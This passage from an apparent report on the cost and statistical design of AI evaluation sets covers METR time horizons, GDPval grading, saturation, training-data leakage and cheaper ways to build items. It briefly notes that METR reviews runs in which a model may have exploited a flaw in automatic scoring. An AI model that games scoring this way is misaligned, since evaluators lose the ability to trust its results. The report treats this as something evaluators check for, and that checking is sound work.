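The bias probably makes the models look more capable than they are. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate workers doing their tasks step by step, to see where a chatbot would save time. Physical work was the most common reason it would save little, and live interaction, real-time monitoring, privacy limits and proprietary systems also accounted for many such tasks. These obstacles overlap heavily with the work that GDPval leaves out. The exact proportions are uncertain because the workers were simulated, but a high score on self-contained tasks doesn't measure performance on the whole job.

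### The arguments for breadth and for depth

The main argument for breadth is that a model's scores in a few fields are a poor guide to its scores in the rest. Suppose a model's true scores vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points (an assumed figure). If a team picks four of the 40 subjects at random and writes 147 items for each, its estimate of the average over all 40 has an interval of about ±14 points. Spreading the same 588 items over all 40 subjects gives ±4. Nearly all the extra error comes from which four subjects the team picked, so writing more items in those four wouldn't help much.

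The problem is worse in practice because teams tend to choose fields with willing experts, checkable answers and likely customers rather than picking at random. Models may do unusually well in those fields because developers also train for them. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance on GDPval varied between fields, with the best models coming close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale work and every model doing poorly in some other sectors.

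Wide coverage is also the only way to find a weakness that nobody expected. Fifteen items are usually enough to distinguish a score of 20% from one of 80%, though not 50% from 60%. A regulator or economist looking for large differences between occupations will therefore learn more from rough scores in 40 fields than from precise scores in four.

The argument for depth is that simpler items, though cheaper to make, may measure something else. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates against professionals were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The same models would therefore score higher on a set that replaced long tasks with short ones, and the intervals around their scores would be narrower. That extra precision would mislead anyone who wants to know how the models perform on long tasks.

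Wan and colleagues built a much broader set than GDPval from real chatbot queries and machine-written ones, at a small fraction of the cost, but they still consider GDPval's data better. GDPval's tasks require finished work, such as a legal brief, while theirs more often cover one step, such as the research for the brief.

Another argument for depth is that models tend to rank in a similar order across fields. Among the models that passed anything on DAYJOB, Finley and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between healthcare and finance, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Wan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.86 between rankings on two groups of 20 work activities. Someone who only wants to find the best general model may therefore need to test in just a few fields.

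This argument works for choosing between models but is weaker for deciding whether to use one at all, because models can rank the same in two fields but succeed at very different rates. Even when rankings are similar, the leader's margin can differ enough to matter to a buyer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in both DAYJOB fields, by 13.1 points in healthcare but only 2.4 in finance. A hospital could treat it as the likely leader, whereas a bank might reasonably choose between the top two on price.

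The choice therefore depends on what the reader has to decide:

| Question | Suitable design | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| How well do models do across the economy on average? | Many fields, a few realistic items in each | How well a model does in any one field |
| In which fields are models unusually weak? | Many fields, more and simpler items in each | Whether a model can do a whole job in a field |
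| Is a model good enough for this kind of work, and which one is best? | One or a few fields, many realistic items in each | Anything about other fields |

A team can also split its budget between screening and depth. With the same 10,000 hours, it could write 20 four-hour items in each of 40 subjects, which takes 3,200 hours and gives ±22 points per subject. The other 6,800 hours would pay for 100 items of 17 hours in each of four subjects, for about ±10 points. The team could choose those four after screening, based on where the scores were surprising or where a mistake would do the most harm.

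Scores on the short and long items wouldn't be directly comparable, since a model that passes 70% of the short items might pass only 20% of the long ones. The four subjects with both kinds of item would show roughly how large the difference is, but four are too few to predict it reliably for the other 36.

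## Costs that recur: human baselines, grading and replacing old items

The 10,000 hours in the last example are all for building items. A team that wants to compare models with people also has to pay people to answer the items. It has to grade the answers of every model it tests, and write new items once the old ones stop being useful. Over a few years, these recurring costs can exceed the cost of building the set.

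### Timing skilled people

A human baseline measures how well, or how fast, qualified people complete an item. METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, relies on baselines more than most because it scores models in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. They timed people with relevant expertise on two collections of software and research tasks and on 66 new, shorter tasks.

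METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of four and 16 hours average to eight. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

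chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The cost of a baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. By comparison, experts redid 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks in only about 130 hours in total.

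A METR researcher's personal post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than $1 million. The work would take at least 3,200 hours, which would cost only $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, but failed attempts also cost money. Assuming that half the attempts fail, that failures take as long as successes, and that each hour costs $150, two successes per task would take 6,400 hours and cost $960,000.

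METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 version of its task suite, which had 228 tasks. METR estimated that 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. The previous version had 14 such tasks, six of them timed, so the suite gained long tasks much faster than METR could time people on them.

Finding people who are able and willing to finish the tasks is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them. Lee expects that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take on a task lasting several weeks. Lee gives about 30 hours for the hardest tasks in the suite, so two successful attempts at each of the 26 untimed tasks would take between 416 and 1,560 hours, which would cost at most $78,000 at $50 an hour.

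METR had similar trouble in another experiment, which measured how much AI tools speed up software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They also believe that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who signed up. Anyone who wants to measure what people can do unaided now faces the same refusals, and paying participants less may change which group of people the baseline describes.

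### What the early-2026 suite could and could not measure

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the interval was this wide because the model had nearly saturated the task suite and because the human completion times for the few very long tasks were often guesses.

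The horizon is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, so locating it requires both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of the tasks, and few of the rest were hard enough to show where its success rate falls below half. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

Adding long tasks makes estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By May, however, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

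METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also compared the quality of models' work with that of skilled people, and the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks. People can be given a fixed time limit when the quality of their work is being compared, but measuring how long they take requires letting them finish.

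METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the originals, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One asks a model to design an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. Such tasks therefore take staff time for each model tested, in addition to the cost of building them.

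### How much errors in human times matter

Most of the long tasks in the January suite had estimated human times, so the horizons could be wrong even if METR graded every attempt correctly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in late November, treating each human time as uncertain instead of exact. The intervals around the horizons became only 14% wider. Errors that vary from task to task largely cancel out, because some times are too long and others too short.

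An error shared by all the tasks doesn't average out. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. ErnestScribbler calculates that a shared error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

That spread also makes a single timing a poor estimate of how long a task typically takes. If the typical time is 32 hours, one person could easily take 14 hours and another 74. Averaging two people's times reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8, and averaging four reduces it to 1.5. A second timing of the same task may therefore improve an estimate of a model's horizon less than a first timing of another task would.

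Using only successful attempts also creates a bias. If several people work on a task for days and give up, the average time of those who finished makes the task look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Correcting for random errors in the human times has the opposite effect. These errors weaken the measured link between a task's length and a model's success, so the fitted curve falls too gently. For a model that completes most of the suite, the curve then crosses 50% at too long a task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it doesn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

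The estimated rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. A bias that grows with task length could change it more, and might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

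Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The short baselines that are cheapest to collect are thus also the least informative.

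### Paying experts to grade every model

A team can reuse a human baseline for as long as the item stays in use, but it has to grade each new model from scratch. In GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model on the 220 public tasks would therefore take 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours if experts make each one separately. At $100 an hour, that would cost about as much as building the 117-item set in the earlier example.

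Building the 220 tasks would have taken 2,420 to 6,160 hours, at the 11 to 28 hours per task estimated earlier. Total grading time would exceed building time by the second model on the lower estimate, and by the fourth on the higher one.

Ranking several models' outputs together takes fewer grading hours per model, because the grader reads the request, the files and the human's work only once. If a grader can rank four outputs in two hours (an assumed rate), each output takes half an hour and the total falls to about 990 hours per model. The models must all be ready at the same time, since grading one that comes out three months later means reading everything again.

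Teams that grade by hand should therefore think twice about repeated attempts, which cost almost nothing when a program does the grading. Suppose a team builds items at B hours each and tests M models on them, with K attempts per item and g hours to grade each attempt. An item then uses B + M × K × g hours in all. Combining this with the earlier formula for the variance of a score gives the number of attempts that makes the scores most precise for a fixed number of hours:

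K = √((variance within items ÷ variance between items) × B ÷ (M × g))

In Miller's example, the variance within items is twice the variance between them. If each item takes 17 hours to build and each attempt takes one hour to grade, the best number of attempts per item is about six for a team testing one model and about two per model for a team testing ten. The table shows what a team can do in each case with 10,000 hours for building and grading.

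| Attempts per item | Items, one model tested | 95% interval | Items, ten models tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 556 | ±4.2 points | 370 | ±5.1 points |
| 2 | 526 | ±3.5 points | 270 | ±4.9 points |
| 4 | 476 | ±3.2 points | 175 | ±5.2 points |
| 9 | 385 | ±3.2 points | 93 | ±6.5 points |

A team that tests ten models with nine attempts per item ends up with a quarter of the items it could have had, and wider intervals. The table doesn't describe GDPval exactly, because GDPval's nine comparisons are three attempts judged by three people each. Patwardhan and colleagues also had a good reason to use several graders, since their experts often disagreed.

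### What automatic grading saves

GDPval's automatic grader removes nearly all of this labour, and its 66% agreement with the experts is close to their 71% agreement with each other. The small difference can still matter, because random disagreements between experts tend to average out over 220 tasks, while a grader that consistently scores a certain style too highly makes the same mistake on every task. Experts can grade a small sample to correct the grader's scores statistically, but this still takes some expert hours for each model.

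DAYJOB relies on an agentic model judge, which works in several steps and can open files. A judge that could read only the final message would miss an error in a spreadsheet. The judge also has to be very accurate, because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. For example, a judge that wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria an attempt met would fail about 18% of perfect attempts at an item with 20 criteria.

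The Remote Labor Index still uses human graders because its projects include 3D models, animation and architectural drawings, which someone has to open and inspect as a client would. Mazeika and colleagues had already found detailed rubrics inadequate, so giving one to a model judge wouldn't have removed the need for people. With 240 projects, each half hour of grading per project adds 120 hours for every model tested.

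Grading by hand may also take longer as models improve. An expert can reject a missing or corrupted file in a minute, but may need an hour to find one misplaced wall in a polished building plan.

People still have to check automatic scoring. METR runs each model six times on every task and scores the results automatically. It then searches for runs in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and several reviewers check the ones it flags. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate.

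### Saturation

An evaluation set is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. MMLU became saturated in about four years. Lee traces its scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A set with more faulty items has a lower ceiling and saturates sooner.

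When models score near the ceiling, they agree on most items and any gap between them is small. If two models score 95% and 97%, reliably detecting the gap takes about 750 items under Wang's approximation for the variance of the difference, far more than most expert-built sets have. Adding similar items to a saturated set is therefore a poor investment, and the team needs harder ones.

Newer sets have lasted less time. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, GPQA was very hard for models in early 2024, but they had saturated it little more than a year later. The same post puts GPQA's cost at about $100,000, which is roughly $220 for each of its 448 questions.

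METR's method was meant to last longer because its tasks take from a few seconds to many hours, and METR can keep the short ones and add longer ones as models improve. But the short tasks no longer help to estimate the best models' time horizons, and the longer ones are the most expensive to baseline.

Changing a set also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. For its January 2026 version, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, changing 40% of them in about ten months. Most of the problem tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or flaws that a model could exploit. METR then re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some were no longer available. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks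 probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR could rerun old models without paying experts to grade every attempt. Regrading 14 models by hand on a set like GDPval would take up to about 28,000 hours.

A team that can't replace a saturated set in time has to rely on other evidence. When Opus 4.6 saturated the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk, Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Such a survey is quick and cheap, but outsiders have reason to distrust employees' judgments about the limits of their own company's product.

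### Leakage into training data

An item can also stop being a useful test because models have been trained on it. AI developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published items, their answers or discussions of them. A model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out.

Suppose a fifth of a set's items have leaked and a model gets all of those right. If its true score is 50%, it will appear to score 60%, while an equally able model trained before the leak will still score 50%. By Wang's approximation, the set would need about 194 items to detect a real 10-point gap, but however many items it had, the scores would not reveal that this gap came from the leak.

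A test can leak even if its exact questions stay private. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR's task topics are public, and only 14 tasks fell in the important range of one to four hours in 2025, a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, even unintentionally. One reader replied that METR's conclusion also rests on a six-year trend and on similar trends in other data. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does little to support any single model's score.

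Keeping items private slows leakage but makes a set less useful to others. OpenAI published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, so for a model that succeeds half the time, outsiders get a 95% confidence interval of ±6.6 points instead of ±2.7. METR runs its private tasks on openly released models only through providers that promise not to retain the data.

Unsolved problems can't have leaked answers, but a reader of the METR researcher's post points out that each one is useful only until somebody publishes a solution. The reader suggests giving each new batch to several models at once, which makes the comparison fair but means finding new problems for the next round.

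### The cost per useful year

A set's useful life ends when models saturate it or when too many of its items leak, whichever comes first. Its yearly cost is then

cost per useful year = (building + baselines) ÷ useful years + yearly grading

Suppose a set has 100 items that each take 17 hours to build, and two people each spend four hours attempting every item to provide a human baseline. At $100 an hour, building costs $170,000 and the baselines cost $80,000. The team tests ten models a year, once per item. Grading takes an hour per attempt, so it costs $100,000 a year. In the last column of the table, a model judge grades the attempts and experts check a tenth of its decisions. All of these inputs are assumed, and the figures exclude the cost of running the models.

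| Useful life | Building and baselines, per year | Total per year, graded by hand | Total per year, graded mostly by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $62,500 | $162,500 | $72,500 |
| 2 years | $125,000 | $225,000 | $135,000 |
| 1 year | $250,000 | $350,000 | $260,000 |
| 6 months | $500,000 | $600,000 | $510,000 |

If the set lasts four years, as MMLU roughly did, hand grading makes up most of the cost, and using a model judge instead saves 55%. If it lasts one year, like GPQA, most of the money goes on building the set and measuring human baselines, and the judge saves 26%. If it lasts six months, the judge saves 15%. Faster progress in AI shortens a set's life, so it makes cheaper construction more valuable than cheaper grading.

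A set also loses useful life while the team is still writing it. If models will saturate it 18 months after work starts, a set that takes six months to build is useful for 12 months. One that takes a year to build is useful for only six, which doubles the cost of building and baselines per year of use.

For tasks like METR's, the trend in time horizons gives a rough idea of how long a new item will stay hard:

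months until half are solved = doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ current horizon)

If the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours and it doubles every 3.6 months, they would be able to complete half of all 160-hour tasks after about nine months. A professional who could spare ten hours a week would need 16 weeks to do one of those tasks, and by then the horizon would have more than doubled. Using 320-hour tasks would raise the minimum cost of each timing from $8,000 to $16,000 but keep the set useful for only another 3.6 months. These estimates assume that the trend continues, and they apply to software tasks with checkable answers. Sets in law or medicine may last longer if models improve more slowly there.

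## Getting more items from each expert hour

When an evaluation set stays useful for only a year or two, most of its cost is in building it, so the obvious way to save money is to use fewer expert hours per item. A team can buy work that experts have already finished, ask experts to correct a model's drafts, or generate many questions from knowledge an expert writes down once. The content of every item still comes from an expert, unlike in sets that language models write alone.

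### Buying finished work

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $15 to $200 per project, with an average of $41. The projects in the final set had a mean original price of $632.60 and a median of $200. The freelancers could sell so cheaply because a client had usually paid for the work already, and they only had to find the brief, input files and finished deliverable, and answer follow-up questions.

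The freelancers supplied 550 projects, of which Mazeika and colleagues report keeping 207, or 38%. The team also found 33 online and got permission to use them, and seven more came from a search for unusual kinds of work. These add up to 247, but the final set has 240, so the team probably dropped a few more at the end. At $41 each, the 550 projects cost about $22,550, or $109 for each one kept, which is about a sixth of the average original price.

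Keeping only a small share of the items matters less here than when experts write them from scratch. Rejecting a purchased project wastes $41, compared with $850 for one of the 8.5-hour drafts in the earlier example. The full cost also includes the team's work checking that each brief was complete, blurring clients' faces, replacing company names and logos with invented ones, and asking for better copies of poor images. Most of this work doesn't need a specialist.

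The drawback is that the team can only choose from what people are able and willing to sell. Mazeika and colleagues accepted only work that freelancers said they had the right to sell, which probably excludes most work done for an employer or under a confidentiality agreement. They left out jobs that involve teamwork or contact with the client, and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most legal work because it contains personal information. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories.

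These exclusions bias the score in different directions. Leaving out client contact removes something models may find hard, which could raise the score. The team also left out content writing projects, because AI could already do many of them and they would have added little information. Excluding them makes the set better at measuring progress on hard work, but its overall score understates how much freelance work AI can do.

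The freelancers' choices may add another bias, since people selling samples are likely to pick jobs that went well. The selection doesn't seem to have favoured quick jobs, though, since completion times in the set match those of 275 jobs by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers.

A company that runs a job platform can reuse old jobs without buying them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at Upwork, turned 322 completed jobs from its records into items for *UpBench*. The client's job post serves as the prompt, and experts wrote 5 to 20 rubric criteria for each job. The experts didn't look at the original deliverable or the client's messages to the freelancer, so the post had to make sense on its own. Yi and colleagues kept only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, and describe them as simple, well-defined and low in complexity. The projects in the Remote Labor Index can be much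 longer, because its freelancers supplied everything needed to complete them.

### Correcting a model's draft

Editing is usually faster than writing. Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues used this to build *DOLOMITES*, a set of professional writing tasks such as drafting a lesson plan or an exhibition catalogue entry. They asked 266 experts from 25 fields to describe two tasks each that they regularly do at work, and kept 519 descriptions. Each description gives the task's aim, its procedure, and the sections that the input and output should contain. It isn't yet an item, because it lacks the details of a specific case, such as a particular class or artwork.

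Language models supplied those details. For each task, a model wrote search queries, and a program collected passages from relevant websites. Google's Gemini Ultra or Bard then used the passages to write up to ten examples, each with a specific input and a finished output. The expert who had described the task chose the most plausible of four versions and corrected it, with access to the source passages and a model's critique of the draft. This produced 1,857 examples from 271 of the tasks.

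Malaviya and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for each description and 20 minutes for each edited example. For each task, three other experts each spent about 15 minutes judging whether it was realistic. That comes to about 1,180 hours, or 38 minutes per example, and about $24,000 at the experts' pay of $20 an hour. Editing the 1,857 examples took 619 of those hours. Writing them from scratch would have taken 3,714 hours, assuming two hours per example.

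The price was low partly because experts needed only a degree and three years' work experience, both self-reported. Editing a draft also risks anchoring, where the final version stays closer to the draft than what the editor would have written unaided. In a sample of 100 edited examples, the experts had added facts to 88 and updated facts in 65, but had deleted facts from only 20. Perhaps the drafts were thin but mostly correct, which is how the experts rated them. Or perhaps the experts let doubtful statements stand, because checking a claim takes longer than adding something they already know. They made the examples about 50% longer on average, which must have left little of the 20 minutes for checking. Malaviya and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

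Anchoring on the situation is probably harder to fix than anchoring on facts. If the expert who wrote DAYJOB's urgent-care task had started from a plausible draft about ordinary Bell's palsy, with the correct treatment, nothing would have prompted them to add the two details that suggest a torn artery. The edited item would have been accurate but much easier.

Drafts could also favour models related to the one that wrote them. This case shows no sign of a large effect. The best Gemini model scored 0.399 out of 1 for factual consistency with the experts' versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.396.

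A team could measure anchoring by having experts write a tenth of the examples without a draft, then comparing models' scores on those examples and the rest. A cheaper precaution is to have each expert write down the situation and the essential points of the answer before seeing any draft.

### Encoding a guideline once

Some fields already have their knowledge written down as rules, and an expert can encode those rules so that a program can generate questions from them. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture, 2025) did this for the World Health Organization's Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), an 80-page handbook of flowcharts and checklists.

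A clinician with over 15 years' experience turned the handbook into a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The nodes are 31 conditions, 79 symptoms, 84 treatments, 15 follow-up schedules and four levels of severity. Each of the 300 or so edges records one relationship, for example that a symptom indicates a condition or that a condition calls for a treatment. A program then makes a question in four steps:

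1. It picks an edge, such as the one from "very severe disease" to "give first dose of intramuscular antibiotics".
2. It picks one of four wordings for that kind of edge, such as one that asks which treatment is recommended.
3. It fills in the condition and a random age at which the condition can occur, such as 21 months.
4. It gathers the treatments for every condition in the same age group, removes the correct answer, and draws three of the rest as wrong options.

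Each edge between a symptom and a condition produces two questions, one in each direction. The program generated 432 questions, which cover 314 separate relationships.

The clinician had to build the graph by hand because PDF-reading software and language models couldn't extract it reliably. Much of the handbook's logic is visual. Colours show how urgent a case is, and a box may apply only to children who reached it through a particular branch. Software that extracts the text without the branches might link a treatment to a condition without recording when the treatment applies. Newer models may read such charts better, but a qualified person would still have to check every edge.

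Lundin and colleagues describe the graph as a significant upfront investment but don't say how many hours it took. If it took 80 hours, and reviewing each question took five minutes (both assumed), the 432 questions would have taken 116 hours, or about 16 minutes each. The program can then produce versions with other ages and wrong options without any new writing. If the guideline changes, the clinician edits a few edges and the program regenerates the questions. Every relationship in the graph also gets a question, so the team knows which parts of the guideline it has tested.

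But the questions test one relationship at a time, whereas a real child may have several symptoms that point in different directions. An error in one edge also affects every question made from it. One clinician both built the graph and reviewed all 432 questions, and Lundin and colleagues say that other clinicians still need to check the work.

Choosing wrong options at random can cause errors even when the graph is correct. As published, the rule removes only the one correct answer from the pool, so a second correct treatment for the same condition could appear as a "wrong" option. In one published example, the question is which condition a child with convulsions most likely has, and the options include both "Very Severe Disease" and "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease". Only the first counts as correct, although the second seems to include it.

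### Templates and variants of one item

A program can also make many variants of one expert item by changing its details. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) produced 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for monitoring equipment such as boilers and chillers. Each rule lists the sensor readings that trigger an alert and the checks or repairs a technician should then consider.

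If a rule applies when C and either A or B are true, the program splits it into two scenarios, "A and C" and "B and C". In each scenario, it uses each recommended action in turn as the correct option and takes the wrong options from dissimilar rules. This produced 5,180 questions, about 44 per rule. The other 1,510 questions ask which action does not belong.

The engineers had developed the rules over several years for use in real buildings, so the set reuses expert work that someone else had already paid for. Experts also reviewed the layout and flow of the generated prompts, which is much quicker than checking 6,690 answers. Some of the automatically chosen wrong options may be reasonable answers. Nine practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of the questions, which could mean the questions are hard, some are faulty, or both.

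Variants save far less expert time when each one needs its own grader. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 110 tasks in which a model researches a topic online and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They wrote some tasks from scratch and adapted others from those. For instance, a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds could become one on gene editing for 15-year-olds. The tasks still took 9 to 18 expert hours each on average, because every task needed a finished example and a tested grading program.

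### How much precision variants add

A model tends to pass or fail variants of the same item together. In tests by Gill and colleagues, the best-performing agent failed 124 checks of one kind, and 84 of those failures came from a single original task. Adding variants therefore improves a score's precision less than adding the same number of unrelated items.

The size of this effect depends on ρ, the correlation between variants of the same source. A source is whatever the variants have in common, such as a template or a rule. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between sources. At ρ = 0, two variants of a source are no more alike than two unrelated items. At ρ = 1, a model gets a source's variants either all right or all wrong.

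Suppose each mark has variance σ², and two marks from the same source have covariance ρσ². The average of m marks from one source then has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m. Averaging over all the sources, with n items in total, gives σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ n, whereas n independent items would give σ² ÷ n. The number of independent items that would give the same precision is therefore

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

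The divisor is called the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. If some sources have more variants than others, the average is a reasonable approximation for m.

With 20 sources, 10 variants of each and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 items give about as much precision as 36 independent items. For a model that gets half of them right, the 95% interval is about ±16 points, compared with ±7 for 200 independent items. The next table shows the effective sample size for 20 sources at several values of ρ.

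| Variants per source | Items | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 27 | 23 |
| 5 | 100 | 86 | 56 | 33 | 25 |
| 10 | 200 | 147 | 71 | 36 | 26 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 338 | 93 | 39 | 27 |
| No limit | No limit | 500 | 100 | 40 | 27 |

However many variants a team makes, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of sources divided by ρ.

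The lowest and highest values of ρ in the table are close to values Qiu measured. ρ was 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository. Tasks from one repository share a setting but pose different problems, so they are almost as good as unrelated tasks. Going from five to ten variants of each mathematics template reduced the typical error by only about 2%.

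Ignoring the correlation makes results look much more certain than they are. In Qiu's test with 100 problems from 10 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. A team can avoid this by estimating ρ from earlier results. On the software tasks, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect for a typical new one. If there are no earlier results, Qiu recommends a trial with several variants of at least 15 sources. Since ρ also depends on the model, a team should recalculate it once it has its own results.

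Estimates of ρ need checking too. De Silva and colleagues report a value of 0.896 for their 5,180 questions, which makes them equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. At that value, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules, but only 7.3% of rule-model pairs are at exactly 0% or 100%. The intervals they calculated from the scores for each rule were 3.2 times as wide as the usual ones. That implies a ρ of roughly 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500, which seems more plausible but is still less than a tenth of the number of questions. When they compared the models rule by rule, the gap between the top two was far from significant.

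The same formula applies to edited drafts. DoLoMiTes has about seven examples per task, so assuming ρ is 0.2, its 1,857 examples would be equivalent to about 860 independent examples.

Variants can still be a good use of hours if they are cheap. Suppose each source takes B hours to create and each variant takes another v hours to check. For a fixed budget, the most precise score comes from

variants per source = √((B ÷ v) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

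The table applies this to the $200,000 budget from the earlier example, which pays for 2,000 hours. A source with one item takes 17 hours. Assuming each extra variant takes half an hour, B is 16.5 and v is 0.5. The intervals are for a model that gets half the items right.

| Correlation | Best number of variants | Sources | Items | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variants made | 1 | 117 | 117 | 117 | ±9.1 points |
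| 0.74 | 3 | 111 | 333 | 134 | ±8.5 points |
| 0.5 | 6 | 102 | 612 | 175 | ±7.4 points |
| 0.2 | 11 | 90 | 990 | 330 | ±5.4 points |
| 0.04 | 28 | 65 | 1,820 | 875 | ±3.3 points |

Adding close copies barely narrows the interval. A set that includes variants posing different problems can be worth several times as much as the originals alone, but those variants take more expert time to write. If an original takes 18 hours, each variant takes nine and ρ is 0.5, the best number of items per source is one, the original itself, so the team should spend all its time writing new originals.

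### What variants are still good for

Variants can test whether a model answers consistently. De Silva and colleagues reworded the questions in a harder version of their set and shuffled the answer options. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 60% on each version of the questions, but got only 48% of them right in both. No model they tested got more than 51.5% right in both.

The similarity between variants makes this kind of comparison more precise, because differences between sources cancel out when a model answers two versions of the same question. At ρ = 0.74, the variance of the measured effect is about a quarter of what it would be if the team compared two groups of unrelated questions.

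An even stricter test is to change a detail that should change the answer. In another version, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as the right answer. None of the eight models chose that answer more than 24% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the original answer, now wrong, 63% of the time. This suggests the models were recognising familiar rules without properly checking the conditions.

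Using several wordings also makes a score depend less on any one of them. In the IMCI set, every model scored lowest on one way of asking about follow-up visits, with scores between 14% and 57%. A set that used only that wording would have made the models look much worse at planning follow-up care.

Fresh variants also make it harder for a model to score well by remembering published questions. A team can generate a new batch for each model it tests, which could keep the original expert work useful for longer. The protection is limited because a developer with access to the templates can generate practice questions too, and Lundin and colleagues have published their code.

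A model may also have learned the guideline itself from its training data. Rewording the questions can't rule this out, and for a medical assistant it may be what the user wants. The danger is that the model has learned an old version. When the guideline changes, a team can update the graph and check whether the model still gives the old advice on questions whose correct answers have changed.

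## Generating items with language models instead of experts

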